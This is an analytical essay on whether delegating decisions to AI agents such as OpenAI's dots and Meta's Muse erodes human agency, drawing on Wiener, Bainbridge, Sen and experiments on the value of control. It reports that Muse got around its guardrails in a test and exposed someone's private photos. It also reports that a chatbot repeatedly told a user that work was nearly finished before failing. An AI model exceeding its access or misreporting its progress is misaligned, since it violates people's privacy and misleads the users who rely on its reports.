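# Does delegating decisions to faster, better-calculating systems erode human agency? How to test the claim

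## Delegation, agency and the rival claims

Delegation means letting a system make a decision that a person would otherwise make, whether or not the person keeps the right to overrule it. People delegated decisions to machines long before artificial intelligence. A thermostat, for example, decides when the boiler fires. The range of delegated decisions has since grown, and software agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps and act on other services, now shop, make bookings and write letters for ordinary users. Engineers, mathematicians and psychologists have argued since at least 1960 about whether delegating decisions to machines that are faster and better at calculating weakens human agency, which in the loosest sense is people's ability to shape what happens to them and around them. The answer depends heavily on how one defines agency.

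OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a December 2026 announcement about the company's personal agents, called dots, describes one everyday use. A dot detects that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

That is *advice*, because the system recommends and sends no request until the owner says yes. Under a *veto*, the system decides unless the person overrules it. The dot would tell the owner that it will file the request at six o'clock, and silence would count as consent. Under *full delegation*, the system's decision is final, and the owner learns of the refund from a bank statement. All three can produce the same $300, but they differ in what happens when the owner is busy or asleep and in who would catch a mistake. Even advice delegates something, since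 the dot picked the television from everything it might have looked at, and the owner never sees the other options.

Commercial agents mix these arrangements. OpenAI has users approve every purchase. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* also describes a new activity view that lets users see running tasks and stop them, which amounts to a veto over work already under way. Meta's agent, Muse, asks before it sends an email or completes a purchase but does "low-risk" tasks without approval, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. A machine helps decide what counts as "low-risk". A separate agent monitors what Muse plans to do and in certain cases prompts it to seek authorisation, as Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026) reports.

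Muse, which Meta released in September, can also open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). Shopping is the most common use, at an average of $200 a purchase, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Dots, which can reserve restaurant tables and order groceries, reached OpenAI's $20-a-month subscribers worldwide in December. The number of accounts is a poor measure of how many decisions people have handed over, but people are plainly using these agents outside the laboratory.

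### Five senses of agency

*Felt control* is a person's experience of causing an outcome. Someone who phones a restaurant and negotiates a table for eight o'clock has it, but they may not if a system makes the same booking and adds it to their calendar. Felt control has fallen if people who delegated a decision rate themselves, right after the event, as less the cause of the outcome than people who made the same decision themselves and got the same result. The results have to match because a good outcome could affect the ratings.

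*Independent capacity* is how well and how persistently a person makes decisions without the system. An example is how well a driver who has followed a navigation app for years can cross the city when their phone is dead. Researchers can test for a decline by taking the system away. If capacity has declined, former users will choose worse or give up sooner than comparable people who never had the system.

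A person can have the right to overrule a system without having *effective control*, which means that the outcome changes when the person has good reason to change it. For example, the owner of a dot who opens the activity view only after the wrong order has shipped had a stop button but no effective control. An experimenter can detect the loss of effective control by planting an error that the person would want to correct. If the error reaches the outcome more often than it did when the person made the decision, effective control has fallen.

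*Value match* is how well a system's choices for a person fit the values that person holds on reflection. OpenAI lists apartment-hunting among a dot's tasks. Even a dot that works properly might find a flat under budget and close to the office for someone who, given an evening to think, would pay more to live near a sister. If value match has fallen, people with time and full information will reject a larger share of the choices a system made for them than of the choices they made themselves. Commercial incentives are a reason to test for this, since Meta plans to charge businesses fees on transactions that Muse facilitates and so would earn money from the sellers while also building the system that shops for the buyer.

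The last sense, *collective decision power*, concerns which groups of people can settle an outcome together, whatever the others do. Suppose any three members of a five-person residents' committee can choose the building's contractor. The committee then signs a three-year contract that gives the choice to an agent whose settings only the treasurer can change. Even if everyone likes the contractors the agent picks, for three years no three of the other four members can force a different choice, while the treasurer can do so alone. Listing every group that can force a result, before and after the delegation, shows which groups have lost that power.

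These five can move in opposite directions within one person's week. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. An American business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. The chatbot told her several times that the work was nearly finished, but it failed ten hours before the meeting, and she made the presentation herself.

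Rhonda had almost no effective control over that task, because her checking gave her no chance to change the result until the last evening. Her independent capacity was intact, since she could still do the work. She told the researchers that AI had, over time, taken her from 60 percent of her potential to more than 80. Beacock and colleagues distinguish this broad sense of capability from the narrower feeling of control over one's actions, so her figure is related to felt control but doesn't measure it. A survey that asked her only whether AI had strengthened her agency would have recorded a yes and nothing about her effective control or independent capacity.

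### Where the worry comes from

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, stated this worry early and precisely. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues that machines can escape human control through speed alone, even if they are no more intelligent than people. People act, see what happened and correct, but the correction can come too late, as when a driver reacts too slowly to avoid a wall. Likewise, if a machine finishes its task before anyone understands how it is doing it, criticism comes too late to matter.

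Wiener's bottle factory is the more instructive case. Its program is set to maximize productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have switched the plant off at any time in those months but did not know it was time to. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which the muscles work but the patient cannot stand, because the body provides no feedback about its position. His argument is therefore mainly about effective control, and it does not address how control feels. The factory also shows a failure of value match, since the owner wanted sales and the program maximized bottle production.

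Wiener also cited a draughts program that could beat its own programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and training. He thought it had therefore escaped that programmer's fully effective control. The programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM, replied in the journal *Science* four months later. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine has no will, that nothing comes out of it that nobody put in, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by the programmer's rules. Two years later, Samuel (1962) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that some problems "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines". Samuel (1981) still disagreed with Wiener. In comments sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, he called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and credited the computer with a very large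 contribution to human progress.

Samuel's reply works well against the fear of a machine that wants to take over, but the bottle factory bankrupts its owner without wanting anything. A second difficulty is that a program's users may not be its makers. Samuel had less reason to notice this in 1960, when he both wrote the draughts program and played against it. Meta's employees program Muse, but people outside the company rely on it. Tracing the machine's intentions back to its maker tells these users whose decisions they are living with, but doesn't assure them that the decisions are their own.

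In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked what happens to knowledge like that of Wiener's driver, who knew how to drive, when a task is automated. She wrote about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may make the process swing around its target after taking over. Operators also have to take over when the process is misbehaving and needs more skill than usual. Those who ran a plant by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but in an emergency there is no time for this.

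Watching an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot attend for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Even an alert operator would face a more basic problem. The computer was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, faster and across more dimensions, yet the operator must judge whether those decisions are correct. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

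Bainbridge saw partial remedies, such as a short spell of hands-on control in every shift. Where operators must check the details, she argued, the computer should make decisions by methods and at a pace they can follow, even when that is technically less efficient. Under a criterion that ranks arrangements only by expected utility, the slower computer would be acceptable only if the benefit of checking made up for the lost efficiency. At one plant that she knew of, operators took manual control on their own initiative, and managers had to stay through the night shift to prevent it.

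Her hardest cases are reactors and aircraft, where an operator may have to take over within seconds or minutes. A grocery order has no such urgency, so I expect the argument to apply to consumer agents mainly where a decision is rare, difficult and urgent.

### Three rival claims

Wiener and Bainbridge together make the best case that delegation erodes agency. People delegate a decision because the system makes it better than they do. They then stop practising and become less able to make the decision or judge the system's work, while the system improves. They keep the formal right to overrule it but have fewer and fewer occasions to use that right well. On this argument, better engineering makes the problem worse, because users stay alert only when the system is clumsy.

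Hardly anyone thinks, though, that hiring a lawyer makes a person less of an agent. The client has never learnt to draft and cannot check the lawyer's work, but leaves with a contract that would not otherwise exist. Those who hold that delegation *enlarges* agency think the same is true of AI systems, and Beacock and colleagues supply good evidence for this view. Their participants most often reported a stronger ability to shape their lives according to their own goals. A parent in Singapore learnt enough about autism services to judge the clinicians treating their son. A German flight attendant overcame a gap in her skills and started making music. People with the least stable lives perceived the largest gains.

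This evidence is limited because the participants were all daily users already and the gains were the ones they perceived. Chatbots mostly give advice, so the study has little bearing on vetoes or full delegation. Several of the researchers work for Google, which makes such systems, though they warn that a boost in perceived agency may not turn into long-term capacity. The lawyer comparison is also imperfect, because a lawyer owes duties to the client and can lose a licence, whereas an agent whose maker collects a fee from the shop is more like a salesman.

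The remaining claim is that agency moves to a higher level. Someone who sets a monthly food budget and tells an agent to keep the fridge full makes one large choice in place of many small ones. Company directors delegate in the same way, and people don't consider them powerless. Delegating is itself a choice, and often a reversible one. OpenAI, for example, lets users delete tasks they no longer want a dot to handle.

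Bainbridge had anticipated this position. She allowed that an operator might monitor a computer at "some meta-level", judging only whether its decisions were acceptable, but asked how anyone could do this if the computer had been given the job because human judgement was inadequate. Her question still needs an answer, because the large choice of whether to delegate gives a person control only while they can tell when delegating has stopped being a good idea. Beacock and colleagues found that participants who felt they had gained agency changed their usage little, even after consequential errors. Rhonda, for example, kept her chatbot after one bad night. People who do this may be sensibly weighing one failure against many successes, or they may have stopped making the large choice at all.

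The three claims lead to different expectations for each sense of agency:

| | Erodes | Enlarges | Moves to a higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt control | Falls | Rises as people get more done | Falls for single acts, holds for goals |
| Independent capacity | Falls, and further with longer use | Falls at most in the delegated task; grows elsewhere | Falls in execution, holds in choosing what to delegate |
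| Effective control | Falls as the system gets faster and better | Rises, with more outcomes in reach | Survives as the power to change goals or withdraw |
| Value match | Drifts as people stop checking | Holds or improves | Holds while people keep revising their instructions |
| Collective decision power | Passes to those who build and configure systems | Spreads to people who could not afford experts | Stays with whoever sets the terms of delegation |

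Skill loss after AI use does not by itself refute any of these claims, because each is compatible with it. Varying the quality of the system distinguishes them better. If delegation erodes agency in the way described, a better system should deepen the losses. If agency has moved to a higher level, people should take decisions back when an experimenter makes the system worse without telling them. It would be evidence against this claim if they kept delegating to a system that now decides worse than they do. The enlargement claim fails if users achieve no more of what they set out to do than comparable people without the system. The erosion claim fails if long-term users decide as well without the system as people who never had it, and catch planted errors as often as people did before.

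### Better at which task?

The dispute presupposes a system that is faster and calculates better. Its speed is rarely in doubt, but whether it calculates better needs checking for each task. As early as 1960, Wiener noted that the draughts machines that beat their programmer were still clumsy in the endgame.

Muse is uneven in the same way. Meta employees who tested it described their experiences in internal posts, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times. One employee found Muse so useful for holiday logistics that it became "the third participant" on a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia. In another test, the agent was asked to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it got around its guardrails and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos.

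Neither post is an experiment, and the honeymooner had no travel agent planning the same trip for comparison. But the contrast fits Bainbridge's observation that a computer outperforms a person when somebody can fully specify the decision. Flight times and hotel prices are easy to write down. Any babysitter knows that a question about toys doesn't give them permission to open a private photo library, but that is hard to state as a rule.

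A trial must first measure how well the person and the system each perform the same tasks alone. If the system is worse, a person who refuses to delegate is showing good judgement, and one who delegates and gets a poor result has suffered from a bad tool rather than a loss of agency.

### What experts believe

Experts lean towards worry but don't agree much on what to worry about. For *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technologists, executives, academics and activists whether, by 2035, designers would build AI-powered systems so that people can easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the 540 who responded, 56% said no. The other 44% said, in Pew's wording, that they "hope or expect" so, which combines a wish with a forecast. Pew describes the canvass as nonscientific.

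One respondent complained in a blog post, also titled *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), that the question could be read as asking whether any technology could leave people in control, whether some such technology will exist, or whether most technology will be like that. The respondent thought that the technology would exist but doubted that people would be using it. That view could be counted as either a yes or a no.

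A larger study, covering AI risk in general, came three years later. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth when all the experts named the three risks that most concerned them, but twentieth by rated severity.

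Part of that gap may come from the severity scale, which covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, damage to democratic norms and loss of privacy, but not a person's declining ability to decide. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have weighed concerns that the scale does not fully capture, or that people may worry more about risks outside their own field. Power centralisation, which bears on collective decision power, ranked near the top on both lists, and 23.5% of the experts put it among their three main concerns.

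Neither panel's answers can settle which of the rival claims is right. Saeri and colleagues caution that their experts specialise in AI risk and have no track record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers. They also say that the panel's disagreement over who is exposed to a risk is largely factual, so better evidence could resolve it, while disagreement over who should be responsible for the risk is largely about values. The question of agency involves both facts and values. Whether people who have used an agent for a year can still plan a trip without it is a factual question, which neither study tested. If the agent plans better trips, whether losing that ability matters depends on what making a decision is worth to a person, apart from the result.

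## What a utility-based efficiency criterion counts and leaves out

An *efficiency criterion* ranks arrangements only by the expected utility of their outcomes, net of costs. It leaves out any value that making a decision has for the person who makes it, apart from the result. Utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If a restaurant has a 90% chance of serving a good dinner, worth 10 to the diner, and a 10% chance of serving a bad one, worth 2, booking it has an expected utility of 9.2.

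The rule for delegation compares two such sums:

delegate if EU(system) − C(system) > EU(person) − C(person)

EU is expected utility, and C covers costs such as fees and the time it takes to decide or to check.

When a decision affects several people, economists extend the idea with one of two tests. A change passes the Pareto test if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Few real changes pass, so in 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test, which requires only that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still be better off. Suppose a clinic lets a system draw up its staff rota. Patients gain $300 a week in shorter waits, and nurses lose $200 in awkward shifts. The change fails the Pareto test because the nurses lose. It passes Kaldor-Hicks because the patients could pay the nurses $200 and keep $100, although the test doesn't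 require them to pay.

Neither test depends on who decides. The residents' committee signed away its choice of contractor, and that arrangement would pass even the Pareto test if every member liked the agent's picks.

### The price of a lost skill

Take a person who is right in 80 of 100 cases and a system that is right in 90. Every correct decision is worth the same, and costs are equal. After delegating for a long time, the person has lost practice and would now be right in only 72 cases alone. The system is available 95% of the time, and the person fills in for the rest. The number of correct decisions per hundred is

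0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 72 = 89.1

Without delegation, the person would make 80 correct decisions per hundred. Someone who delegated but kept the old skill would make 89.5, so losing the skill reduces correct decisions by 0.4 per hundred. But the person who lost it now makes 28 mistakes per hundred when working alone, up from 20.

| System available | Correct per 100 with delegation | Cost of the lost skill |
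|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.8 | 0.08 |
| 95% | 89.1 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 86.4 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 81.0 | 4.0 |
| 40% | 79.2 | 4.8 |

Delegation produces more correct decisions unless the system's availability falls below about 44%. The more dependable the system, the less the person's lost skill reduces that number, because the person needs the skill less often. At 95% availability, delegation would come out ahead even if the person got every case wrong when the system was down, because the system alone would make 85.5 correct decisions.

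The arithmetic is sound if all that matters is getting decisions right and every decision matters equally, but some may matter more than others. Bainbridge's plant operators had to take over when the process was going wrong, which is when mistakes are serious. For the lost skill to cancel the whole gain in this example, a decision made while the system is down would have to matter about 24 times as much as an ordinary one, which is plausible in a reactor but hard to imagine for groceries.

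The example also assumes that the person would have stayed at 80. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) drops that assumption. In its mathematical model, skill grows with practice and decays with delegation, and people delegate more whenever the system's results beat their own. This feedback leads to either full skill with no delegation or no skill with full delegation. With the model's default settings, a learner who is exactly as good as the system, at half the maximum skill, ends up with full skill if they begin by delegating less than a third of their tasks and with no skill if they begin by delegating more. A better system widens the range of starting points that lead to no skill.

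Delegation can therefore raise performance at first but leave the learner worse off in the long run than using no AI. But in this model anyone who keeps practising alone eventually becomes perfect, and so overtakes any imperfect system. A veteran who has been right in 80 cases for twenty years has no such improvement to lose. Huang and Vishnoi present the model as qualitative and do not calibrate it to human behaviour. It implies that a trial should compare trainees who delegated with trainees who spent the same months practising, rather than with their own starting scores, which are too low a bar.

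Somebody also has to check that the system's figure of 90 stays accurate, and lost practice makes people worse at that too. As one remedy, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests giving junior staff tasks at the edge of their growing skill. Under an efficiency criterion, this training is justified only if better decisions later outweigh its drawbacks.

### Why choosing carries no weight

This calculation includes the harm from lost skill, however small, but assigns no value to the act of choosing. In standard consumer theory, a set of options is worth as much as its best member. In symbols, V(S) = max u(x) for x in S, where S is the set and u(x) is the utility of option x. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pointed out in *Freedom of Choice* (1987) that if every option disappears except the one the consumer would have picked anyway, then under the theory, the consumer is "exactly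 as well off" as before.

A utility-based efficiency criterion would count no loss if a person delegated every decision to a system that always picked their favourite option. Under this criterion, a veto has value only through the errors it prevents. Where people make a system's decisions less accurate by overruling it, the veto counts as a loss.

Economists did not always think this way. Sen quotes Hicks, co-author of the compensation test, as saying that the classical economists who followed Adam Smith treated the claim that economic freedom promotes efficiency as "no more than a secondary support" for freedom.

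The criterion gives extra options a value when people are unsure what they will want. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes a graduate, Jill, who may turn out to prefer teaching or civil engineering. Suppose each is equally likely, her favourite is worth 10 and the other career is worth 4. If she can only teach, her expected utility is 7. With both careers open it is 10, so the engineering option is worth 3 today even if she ends up teaching. But a system that found out her preference on the day and enrolled her accordingly would also deliver 10, so the criterion values having the option available, regardless of who chooses.

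### Sen on process and agency

Sen separates two aspects of freedom. The *opportunity* aspect is what a person is actually able to achieve, and the *process* aspect is how it comes about. In *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005) he imagines a woman, Natasha, who decides to go out for the evening. If authoritarian guardians of society force her to stay at home, she loses both aspects. If they order her to go out, she does what she wanted to do, but her freedom is still reduced because she had no say in it.

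Natasha never agreed to let others decide for her, but the owner of a shopping agent did. Some of Sen's readers take process freedom to mean making every choice oneself, so any delegation would be a loss of that freedom. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Sen's view of a good life was too "athletic" because it required people to bring about every good thing in it by their own effort.

Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, defends Sen against this charge. In Sen's example, doctors withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because they know the patient would refuse it. Sen counts this as liberty because the patient's preference decides what happens, even though the patient does nothing. Pettit adds that the preference must be decisive whatever its content, since otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. He also requires that the preference's power to decide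 not depend on the goodwill of somebody more powerful.

These conditions distinguish delegations that a satisfaction survey would treat as the same. For example, an agent might buy its owner the kettle she wants, but would have steered her to that kettle even if she had wanted another, because its seller pays a commission. She gets what she wants, but her preference is not decisive. An experimenter could detect this by changing what people want and recording whether the purchase changes too. Goodwill is harder to test, because an agent may follow its owner's preferences for years until its maker changes the terms.

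Sen also distinguishes agency from well-being, as two ways of looking at a person, "neither of which can subsume the other" (abstract to *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*). Keleher (2014) explains in *Sen and Nussbaum* that well-being concerns how good a person's own life is, while agency concerns all the goals that the person has chosen and has reason to pursue, including goals such as protecting the environment that may not benefit them. An agent that found its owner cheaper flights might improve her well-being while setting back her goal of flying less.

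Keleher objects to one part of Sen's account, in which people can succeed as agents even when they had no part in what happened. Suppose Alex wants chocolate cake, and Bailey bakes one by mistake. Keleher argues that Alex's goal is met, but not through any power of Alex's. If Bailey had baked it because Alex would have chosen it, Alex would have had what Sen calls effective freedom. Keleher doesn't conclude that more direct control is always better, since people who post letters would gain nothing from having to choose the van and the airport for each one. When a system makes decisions for someone, then, an outcome that matches the person's goal is weak evidence of agency unless the system acted on the person's wishes.

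Sen's framework is hard to use in a trial mainly because it supplies no weights. Delegation may give people more of what they want and less say in how they get it, and Sen offers no formula for weighing one against the other. He leaves the weights open on purpose, because he thinks a fixed list of valuable freedoms drawn up by theorists would pre-empt the public discussion that ought to settle them. An experimenter can respect that by asking the people affected to set the weights before anyone sees the results.

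### Counting options

In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu went to the opposite extreme and looked for a measure of freedom that used no information about preferences. Foster sets out the three conditions, or axioms, that they imposed on a ranking of option sets:

- Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
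- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared one from both, leaves their ranking unchanged.

Each axiom seems modest, but together they allow only one ranking of sets of options, by the number of options in each. For example, being able to get to work only by bus offers as much freedom as being able to get there only by train. If a bicycle is added to both, bus-or-bicycle equals train-or-bicycle. The bicycle alone also equals the car alone, so adding the train to both makes train-or-bicycle equal train-or-car. Any two pairs therefore offer equal freedom. By the second axiom, a pair offers more freedom than a single option, and adding the same new option to both shows that three options offer more than two. The same argument extends to sets of any size.

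The problem starts with the first axiom, which treats a person whose only option is a job they love as no freer than one whose only option is a job they hate. Foster shows that the counting result depends mostly on this axiom, because relaxing the other two still leaves little more than counting, perhaps up to some maximum. On a pure count, 41 brands of toothpaste offer more freedom than 40 careers. Counting is defensible if an evaluator knows only that the options differ, but people usually have preferences that an evaluator could ask about.

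This matters for delegation because agents shorten lists of options. An agent that shows its user three flats instead of three hundred may leave the user better off. Foster describes a compromise under which freedom increases only if the number of options or the quality of the best one rises and neither falls. This avoids absurd results but leaves many pairs of option sets unranked, including most cases where a shortlist drops poor options and adds a better one.

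The economist Robert Sugden has another reason for valuing options. Psychologists have found that preferences shift with context, so satisfying them is a poor standard for policy. Sugden proposes judging institutions by how much opportunity they give people. An opportunity is something a person can bring about if they choose to. He argues that more opportunity is always in a person's interest because it lets them satisfy whatever preferences they turn out to have.

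By this criterion, a new agent can look like pure gain because it lets its owner do things that were out of reach before, and the owner can choose to ignore it. The owner has that choice only while still able to do the task alone. An owner who loses the skill also loses the opportunity to make the decision unaided, even though nobody has forbidden it.

Later critics, drawing on Sen, accept that opportunities matter but object that Sugden neglects the process of choosing. A very long list of options can overwhelm people, and extra options can hide the good ones or make others look better by comparison. Someone may then prefer fewer options and feel more in charge. The critics would focus policy on clearer information and better decision-making skills. These are harder to measure than opportunity, and focusing on them brings back the problem Sugden wanted to avoid, since somebody has to judge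 which ways of forming a preference are good.

### Does agency need its own term?

All these alternatives are ways for people to evaluate an arrangement from outside. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) instead propose that an AI system pursue human agency as a separate goal alongside its task. They argue against the common aim in AI safety research of building systems that do what people intend. Such a system treats intentions as fixed, but a system that constantly advises people also shapes what they intend. Simple wants are easier to satisfy than complicated ones, so they argue that optimising for satisfied users will tend to simplify what users want. People may not notice, because they can still feel in control after losing it.

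Mitelut and colleagues define a person's agency as a sum over the goals open to that person. Each goal counts according to how much it would contribute to long-term well-being and how achievable it is. The system chooses the action with the highest total of two terms, which measure how well the action fits what the person intends and how much agency it leaves to everyone affected. When an action reduces a goal's value, the agency term multiplies the remaining value by a penalty weight. They write that the penalty allows for the possibility that no economic gain could make up for lost agency.

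The formula does not deliver this. Suppose a goal is worth 10, and counts as zero if nobody can reach it. With a penalty weight of 0.5, an action that halves the goal leaves it contributing 2.5, and an action that destroys it leaves it contributing nothing. Destroying the goal therefore lowers the total by at most 10, and any larger gain outweighs it. With a weight of −100, the halved goal would contribute −500 but the destroyed goal would still contribute zero, so the system would score higher by destroying the goal than by damaging it. Penalising the size of the drop would fix this, but only an unlimited penalty or an outright ban would ensure that no gain could outweigh a loss of agency.

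Their simulations show more clearly what an efficiency criterion can miss. A simulated person chooses 10,000 times among four options that pay equally well in the long run. At first an AI system only watches. One option always pays 1, and the others pay 4, 10 or 100, with probabilities of 25%, 10% and 1%. A standard learning method that gives recent payoffs more weight rates the option that pays 10 best 31% of the time and the one that pays 100 best only 18% of the time.

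In another version there is no AI, and the value of each option to the person drifts at random. The person keeps choosing all four options about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI system that recommends the option it estimates the person values most. Each recommendation raises that option's value slightly, by 1/200 of the size of the random drift. By the end, the person picks a single option almost every time. They also collect significantly more reward than without the AI, so an efficiency criterion would count the change as an improvement.

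The simulation is weak evidence about real systems because the modellers built in the nudge. The nudge also has more effect than its size suggests, because steady pushes accumulate while random ones mostly cancel out. If 10,000 pushes of size one go up or down by chance, the net shift is typically about 100, but 10,000 steady pushes at 1/200 of that size add up to 50. The AI doesn't remove any options. The person has come to value one much more than the other three, as happens when somebody takes up the cello and loses interest in television. Whether that is a loss of agency depends on how the change came about, which the simulation cannot establish.

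Mitelut and colleagues then test a remedy, a hard limit on how far the AI can shift the value of an option. The limit keeps choices more varied, a result they call trivial. They do not simulate the agency term they argue for. They also concede that computing an action's effects on everyone's future agency may be intractable, and suggest starting by checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

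Other researchers have looked for measures that are easier to compute. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals and proposes that AI systems should increase it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends the approach to whole populations and adds a rule for combining different people's power fairly. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a related idea to computer programming. Its assistant learns to write predictable code and leave the important design decisions to the programmer, without trying to infer the programmer's goal. So engineers can train a system to leave people with more choices without first working out what they want. But a measure that gives weight to any goal a person might have may, like counting options, reward a system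 for protecting possibilities that nobody cares about.

### Agency as one more good

Defenders of the efficiency criterion can reply that if people value making their own decisions, that value belongs in the utility function. Suppose each correct decision in the worked example is worth $10. Delegation adds 9.1 correct decisions per hundred, worth $91, but the person gives up making 95 decisions. They should therefore delegate unless they would pay more than about 96 cents to make each decision personally. Economists can estimate the amount people would pay, called the *control premium*, from what they give up in experiments to make their own decisions.

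The reply also answers much of the case for a separate agency term. Adding such a term to a system's objective with a finite weight sets a rate at which agency can be traded for everything else, as a price does. The two sides disagree only about losses that should not be allowed at any price, such as losing the power to switch a system off.

Sen worked out a version of this reply in 1987 and found a problem with it. The act of choosing can be counted as part of the outcome, so that picking x from a large set is a different outcome from getting x when nothing else is on offer. Fasting is an example, because a person fasts only if they could have eaten. But economists test whether choices are consistent with a standard axiom, under which someone who picks x from a large set should also pick x from any subset that contains it. Once "x from the large set" and "x from the small set" count as different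 goods, no pattern of choices can violate the axiom. If the value of choosing can vary freely from one set to the next, the theory fits any behaviour and so predicts nothing. To be useful, the reply has to assume that this value stays reasonably steady across sets.

That price also may not measure how much a person cares about a decision, because it depends on how much money they have. Someone short of money may hand over a decision for 50 cents when a rich person who cares no more about it would refuse $5. Sen warned in *Human Rights and Capabilities* against using market prices to decide what counts as an advantage. Adding up individual prices also doesn't reliably measure the loss to a group. If a committee member sells a vote for $20, two colleagues may lose the majority they were relying on, and the $20 does not include their loss.

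The assumption of stable preferences is harder to defend, because delegation may change how much people want to choose. Suppose someone would pay a dollar to make each decision in the worked example. Under the criterion, this person should not delegate. They delegate anyway, get used to it, and a year later would pay only 50 cents. By the new figure, they were right to delegate from the start, and nothing in the criterion determines which figure should count. Sen made a similar point about a disabled person who has come to terms with being unable to move about freely. If the person is content, a measure of utility would miss what they lack.

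Designers of AI systems face the same problem. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* points out that in assistance games, in which a system learns what a person wants by interacting with them, the designer has to assume that a true utility function exists and that the system can identify it. If the interaction changes what the person wants, there may be no single function to find.

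A trial can check whether preferences stay stable enough. Experimenters could measure the control premium before people start delegating and again months later, and do the same for a comparison group that never delegates. If the two groups' premiums stay similar, a single utility figure that includes the value of choosing may be good enough. If the premium falls only among those who delegated, they may have learnt that choosing was a chore, or they may have stopped missing something they used to value. A single figure would not distinguish these explanations, so experimenters would have to report agency separately from decision quality.

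## Measuring what people will pay to keep a decision

Someone who turns down a good investment adviser may enjoy choosing her own shares, or she may think she picks better ones. Only the first motive counts towards the control premium, which excludes any advantage in the outcome. She might also refuse because the adviser takes bigger risks than she likes, or because she has no idea what the adviser will do. The same choice fits several motives, which economists call an identification problem. An experimenter has to rule out every motive but the first before putting a price on control.

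The simplest approach is to use a task at which nobody can be skilled. *The Intrinsic Value of Control* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2016) reports an experiment in which 26 people chose between pairs of coloured shapes, and a correct choice won £10. The researchers let participants believe that hidden rules made some shapes better, but the winners were random, so a person's own choice earned £5 on average. After 120 rounds of practice, each new round came with an adviser whose success rate and fee appeared on the screen. Delegating to an adviser who is right 95% of the time and charges £3 earns about £6.50 on average, so anyone who cares only about money should delegate.

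Participants were as likely to delegate as to choose for themselves only once the adviser was worth £7.53, a control premium of £2.53 over the value of their own choice. The premium was £2.85 in rounds where a wrong choice lost £10. When delegating would have won them more money, participants still kept the decision 42% of the time. They made the opposite mistake, delegating to an adviser worth less than their own choice, only 3% of the time.

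Overconfidence doesn't seem to explain the premium. Participants estimated their own accuracy at 49.9% on average, which was almost exactly right, and adjusting for each person's estimate left the premium unchanged. But they gave that estimate only once, at the end. Someone who believed halfway through that they had worked out the rules, and later changed their mind, would have kept decisions out of overconfidence that the final estimate missed.

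### Pricing both sides of a delegation

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) uses a method that does not rely on what people say about their own skill. One player, the principal, has the right to run a project and can hand that right to another player, the agent. Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions and chooses an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. In most of the games, one version pays the principal more and the other pays the agent more. Effort costs points, and each additional unit costs more than the one before.

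The principal names the lowest effort at which she would let the agent take over, without knowing what effort the agent has already committed to. If the agent's effort is at least that high, the agent runs the project. She therefore only has to find the effort at which she would be equally happy delegating or keeping control, whatever she guesses about the agent.

In one of the games, success pays the principal 220 points if she runs the project and 190 if the agent does, and failure pays 100. A principal who cares only about her average earnings does best with an effort of 60, which costs her 36 points:

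0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136

An agent who makes an effort of 40 would earn her the same, at no cost to her:

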